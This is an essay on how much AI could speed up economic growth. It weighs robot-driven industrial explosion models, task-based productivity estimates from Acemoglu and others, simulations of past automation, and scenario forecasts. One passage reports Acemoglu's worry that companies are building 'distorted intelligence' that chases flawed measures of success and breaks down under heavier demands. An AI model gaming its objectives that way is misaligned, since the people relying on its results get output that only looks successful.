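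Averages can also hide bottlenecks. The model of the transition groups the economy into 71 sectors, so a shortage of one specialised product may not show up within a much larger category. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips were a likely example, since their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the necessary capital to hold the economy back, but accepted that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. However, even an input that accounts for a small share of cost can limit production if nothing can replace it.

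*The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. It tentatively estimates that robots able to build more robots would double in number in about one year. Today's robots cannot reproduce themselves, so the difference does not refute the estimate, but it is another reason for caution because it shows how far the estimate goes beyond experience.

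Growth also depends on demand for the output. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if owners spent their whole income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for three doublings if poorer people can pay for it. Rivalry between states could sustain demand for longer, but households would not gain much abundance from an economy that doubled every year to make drones.

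All of these estimates assume full automation. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder's estimate is still a serious challenge to critics who accept full automation but expect growth of only a few percent. They need to explain what would hold back machine reproduction for decades, and a six-year wait for a transformer is too short to do that.

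### Ores, oil and substitutes

Copper is the bulk metal most likely to become a problem. Miners worked ore containing about 2 percent copper in 1900 and about 0.5 percent today, so they now process four times as much rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that the equipment needed per tonne would double in an economy five times larger than today's and more than triple in one ten times larger. At that point, ore grades would be close to about 0.1 percent, below which copper is locked inside ordinary minerals and could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract.

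Yet doubling the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the economy's calculated growth rate only from 0.788 to 0.786, because mining is such a small part of production. The doubling allows for poorer ore but not for the years companies spend finding deposits and opening mines.

Oil is a harder limit. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain, while building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Growth on that scale would need other sources of energy. With nuclear plants running round the clock at projected 2030 costs, the economy would double in about 1.4 years instead of 0.9. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, it would take 1.5 years, because panels and batteries tie up a lot of capital. The solar figure is probably too optimistic, since another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*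 pointed out that reliable power needs far more than four hours of storage, and Binder agreed.

The record of substitution supports the optimists for most bulk materials. Aluminium conducts only 61 percent as well as copper of the same thickness, but it weighs a third as much, and utilities already use it for most overhead power lines. Motors and transformers that use aluminium instead of copper are about 30 percent larger. Batteries that need no cobalt already have a significant share of the market. Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace. Ferrite magnets can be used instead, but their energy product, a standard measure of magnetic strength, is only about a tenth as high. The elasticity of substitution therefore differs a great deal between materials, and a shortage of dysprosium, which keeps powerful magnets working at high temperatures, could last much longer than a shortage of copper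 wire.

### Physical work that still needs people

The economy Binder describes cannot start until robots can build, mine and repair without human help. Binder expects this to follow soon after AI can do all remote work, since controlling a robot is a kind of remote work. Operators have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which suggests the missing part was a cheap and competent controller.

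Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, takes the opposite view. In Restrepo's model, computers eventually take over all essential work. Bara adds Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things that are easy for people, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard for machines, while logic and mathematics need relatively little computing. If computers remain unable to do even one essential physical task, people keep doing it and labour keeps a positive share of income. In Bara's example, AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

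Those dates deserve little weight. Bara starts with 10²² computing operations a year for the whole world, but a single eight-chip server of the kind Binder describes performs nearly 10²⁴. The example also has only about half a million workers. More realistic figures for computing and labour would change both dates considerably. The logic, though, depends on whether some essential physical task remains too hard or too expensive to automate, and for how long, rather than on the dates themselves.

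A long delay could prevent explosive growth even if automation were eventually complete. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years, or about 12 percent growth a year. They consider such slow automation unlikely and think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible delay. They also expect growth to be concentrated near the end, because the last tasks to be automated hold back all the others.

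Partial automation could greatly increase output before then. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone whose job had disappeared could move to the remaining tasks, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. Like the example of the hundred workers, the argument assumes that people can change jobs freely. It works well if most people can learn the remaining jobs quickly. If those jobs require experienced high-voltage electricians, the shortage will begin much sooner, and training more electricians will take years.

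## How much growth: estimates from task data and from past automation

Growth from partial automation depends on how much of the economy's work AI takes over and how much money it saves on that work. Multiplying the two gives the best-known low estimate, a gain of less than 1 percent over ten years. Economists who put other numbers into the same formula get gains up to ten times as large. Simulations based on the history of automation range from a barely noticeable acceleration to infinite income before 2060.

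### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024) uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that when some tasks become slightly cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by those tasks' share of GDP times their average cost saving. If tasks that account for 4.6 percent of GDP become 14.4 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.66 percent. The theorem assumes that the freed workers and machines are put to other uses.

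The 4.6 percent comes from two studies. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of each of about 19,000 work tasks AI could do. Acemoglu kept the tasks with a rating above one half, weighted them by wages, and found that they made up 20 percent of US labour. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that within ten years firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks exposed to computer vision. Acemoglu applied that figure to all AI because he had no better one, and 23 percent of 20 percent is 4.6 percent.

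Acemoglu bases his estimate of the cost saving on experiments with early models. People did writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT, and customer service workers resolved problems 14 percent faster with an AI assistant. The average is 27 percent, but labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of the affected work, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent. He left out an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, because the task suited the tool unusually well. Including it would raise the ten-year gain to 0.89 percent.

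Acemoglu then lowered the estimate, because the experiments covered work with clear rules and measures of success, which AI learns easily. About 27 percent of the exposed tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, are harder. Nobody had measured the savings on these, so Acemoglu assumed they were 7 percent of labour costs, half the customer service figure. The calculation becomes 3.3% × 14.4% + 1.3% × 3.7%, or about 0.53 percent. GDP would rise by 0.9 to 1.6 percent across the versions of the estimate, somewhat more than TFP, because firms would also invest in more equipment.

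The method leaves out new products, improvements to tasks that machines already do, and faster scientific discovery, which Acemoglu thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. It also leaves out the cost of reorganising firms around AI, which would lower the estimate. Better models would raise the estimate. But even if AI did all the labour in the affected tasks for free, the gain would be 4.6% × 53.5%, or 2.5% in ten years, so a much higher forecast would require AI to affect a larger share of tasks.

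### The same formula with other inputs

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with Acemoglu's. Their share of exposed tasks is three times as high as his, their share of those tasks that are profitable to automate is 2.2 times as high, and their cost saving is 1.5 times as large. Multiplied together, these differences produce a tenfold gap between the two estimates.

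| Estimate | Exposed work | Share of it that firms automate | Saving on labour | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23% at first | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 |
| *AI Economics* | 18–20% | no deduction | about 90% | 0.7–1.2 points a year |

Part of the disagreement about exposure comes from different readings of the same ratings. In 2025, Arnon wrote *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It started from the same ratings as Acemoglu but found that 40 percent of GDP was exposed. Eloundou and colleagues gave a score of 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent. Acemoglu read the score as exactly 50 percent and excluded those tasks,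 while Arnon counted them at 70 percent. Arnon also gave more weight to tasks that AI could do almost entirely. Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better.

Even so, Arnon expects AI to raise GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s. Growth then returns almost to its old rate, because making a fixed set of tasks cheaper raises the level of output once. Like Acemoglu, Arnon leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation.

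Estimates of how much AI speeds up tasks have changed the most since 2024. *AI Economics* (2026) replaces Acemoglu's inputs with data on how people used Anthropic's Claude in late 2025. The share of wages covered is about the same, but a task that used to take an hour takes about 6 minutes in the new data, compared with the 45 or so implied by the early experiments. This gives an estimate of 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments.

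Speed explains less of that increase than it seems to. With a 90 percent saving on labour, Acemoglu's formula gives 2.2 percent over ten years. Dropping the assumption that firms automate only 23 percent of exposed tasks raises this to 9.6 percent. *AI Economics* drops it on the grounds that people would not use Claude for a task if it weren't worthwhile. That is reasonable for people who use Claude, but others who do the same task may not start using it for years. People also tend to choose AI for the work it does fastest.

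### Productivity data and Acemoglu's position in 2026

In early 2026, the US government cut its estimate of the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, although output had kept growing at a healthy pace. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI was finally raising productivity. Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of such an effect in the profit margins or earnings forecasts of companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first found no effect in national data but changed this view in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

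The revision is evidence of faster productivity growth, but weaker evidence that AI caused it. Output per worker also rises when firms spend heavily on data centres or put off hiring because they are nervous about the economy. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP data can both overstate and understate what AI contributes, and notes that companies often book the cost of training a model as a running expense instead of an investment.

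Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in June he still expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55 percent over a decade, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated and GDP rising by 1 to 1.5 percent. The experiments behind the original savings figure are out of date, so the forecast now depends almost entirely on adoption being slow. If AI added one percentage point to TFP growth in a single year, that gain would exceed the estimate for the whole decade.

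In October 2026, Acemoglu posted questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Gans replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). Acemoglu agreed that AI was potentially transformative, but suspected that companies were building "distorted intelligence", which pursues flawed measures of success and malfunctions more as people demand more of it. Acemoglu's remedy is to confine AI to safe uses. Gans answered that AI can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that confining it would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few organisations. Confining AI would affect growth by reducing the share of tasks that AI takes over, and the forecasts differ widely on that share.

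### What automation did for growth after 1950

Task-by-task estimates describe what AI can do now, while Jones and Tonetti estimate how much of past growth came from automation. When a firm first replaces a worker with a machine, it gains almost nothing, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

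They then imagine that firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but that machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of business income would have been almost zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42 percent. Because of the weak-link effect, further improvements would have added little. TFP growth, which was actually 1.2 percentage points a year, would have been at least 1.0 point lower, a reduction of 87 percent before rounding.

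No statistical office records the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

The 87 percent depends heavily on these answers. If the true pace of automation were half what ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case. The elasticity of substitution matters too. At σ = 0.1 the loss is 57 percent, and at 0.5 it is 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. In a February 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), their answer was still "around half", and the March version is marked preliminary.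 Automation seems to have mattered a great deal, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth in a model where automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving at their past pace, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without the acceleration. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference for 75 years.

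In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, though Jones gives 13 percent for 2040 in slides from May 2026. Income becomes infinite just before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This simulation begins with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so the economy has not been on that path so far.

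The difference between the two futures comes down to one number, Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Above one, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/g

where h is the yearly improvement of people at their tasks (0.5 percent), x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of total output (3 percent). With σ at 0.3 and x at 1.7 percent, Φ is just under one. With x at 4 percent, as in computing, it is about two.

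The cautious simulation is therefore close to the threshold. If σ were 0.5 and the other figures stayed the same, Φ would be 1.3. If x were 2 percent instead of 1.7, Φ would be 1.1. The outcome of "continuing the past" is thus more sensitive to these figures than the gentle curve suggests. Crossing the threshold would not bring an explosion soon, because growth accelerates very slowly when Φ is near one. But even just below the threshold, growth in the model eventually reaches 19 percent a year.

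Critics think both simulations are too slow. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than even the faster simulation allows. The computer industry's record may not be an upper limit for machines that could learn almost any desk job.

*GATE* (2025) is a growth model that includes automation, AI research and the difficulty of adding capital quickly. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that explosive growth appeared in the model sooner than its builders expected, even when AI could do only part of human work. They attribute this to companies' ability to add AI workers far faster than a population can grow.

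This result could hold for a while even with weak links. Suppose AI took over tasks that use 30 percent of the economy's inputs and did them with unlimited productivity. If σ were 0.5 and all the freed inputs moved to the remaining tasks, output would double. If that took five years, growth would average about 15 percent a year before slowing again. Both sides could be right about the mechanism and still disagree about how long the doubling takes.

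### Double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Yet they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

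They argue that double-digit growth needs five conditions to hold together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to human services or scarce physical inputs.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology itself improve explosively.

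If each condition had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But they are not independent, because an AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. The condition about research also isn't strictly necessary, since output grew about 26 percent a year with existing methods in Binder's calculation for an economy run by robots. That calculation assumes full automation and plenty of demand, so it doesn't weaken the reasons for doubting the other conditions.

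Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. This is a weaker claim than the one in their essay, since they would win the bet even if growth reached 12 percent.

Anthropic's own economists, Korinek and colleagues, cover a wider range by modeling three scenarios for 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the share of tasks in each scenario.

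| Scenario | Tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher | 15.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial one is slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline. The median answers of 10,980 US adults also imply roughly the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* places the expectations of about 10 percent of respondents near the extreme scenario. These surveys measure what people expect and are not evidence that it will happen.

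The 15.4 percent growth rate also applies to only one year, in the middle of rapid adoption. The model covers only cognitive work and stops at 2030. Without robots, growth would presumably fall once AI had taken over most of the desk work it could do. In this scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent and unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent, so many people would benefit little from the growth.

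### Research that speeds itself up

In Anthropic's scenarios, faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks such as experiments hold research back. They call this a likely lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback from research to further automation. They contrast their result with work by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which that feedback makes growth explosive.

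Whether research can overcome its bottlenecks depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, research input must rise eightfold each time the stock of ideas doubles to keep ideas growing at the same rate, and the number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long.

AI might expand research fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US AI output, adjusted for quality, grew more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. If AI could do every step of research, growth at that pace would easily overcome the rising difficulty. But if each new drug still needed a two-year trial, a thousand times as many candidate drugs would mostly lengthen the queue for trials. Progress in software and mathematics, where computers can check much of the work, is therefore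 weaker evidence of likely progress in medicine or materials.

### Gains that GDP leaves out

In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, quality-adjusted output grew more than twentyfold a year, while spending on AI computing grew by about 140 percent. Most of the improvement reached users as lower prices, and GDP measures such gains poorly when a service becomes free or replaces unpaid work at home.

Suppose a family pays a tutor $500 a month and then switches to a free AI tutor that is just as good. If the family spends the $500 on restaurant meals instead, its total spending is unchanged. The family now has both the lessons and the meals, but statisticians record no gain unless they treat the free tutor as a cheaper version of the paid one.

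*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* explains how new goods can lower measured growth while making everyone better off. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods whose production improves 10 percent a year and the rest on goods that never improve, so growth is 5 percent. Then a new medicine appears, and people choose to spend 80 percent of their income on it. If its production does not improve and spending on everything else shrinks in proportion, only 10 percent of spending still goes on improving goods, and growth falls to 1 percent. People are better off because nobody had to buy the medicine, but statisticians can't measure the gain from its arrival because it had no earlier price.

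Growth forecasts are therefore more useful for estimating tax revenue, and how much people can spend on rent and other things that still cost money, than for estimating the benefits of AI.

GDP can also overstate the benefits of AI. Acemoglu cites an experiment in which students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others did, but $19 a month to have everyone they knew leave, including themselves. In a deliberately speculative extrapolation, he estimates that manipulative uses of AI could add 2 percent to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption.
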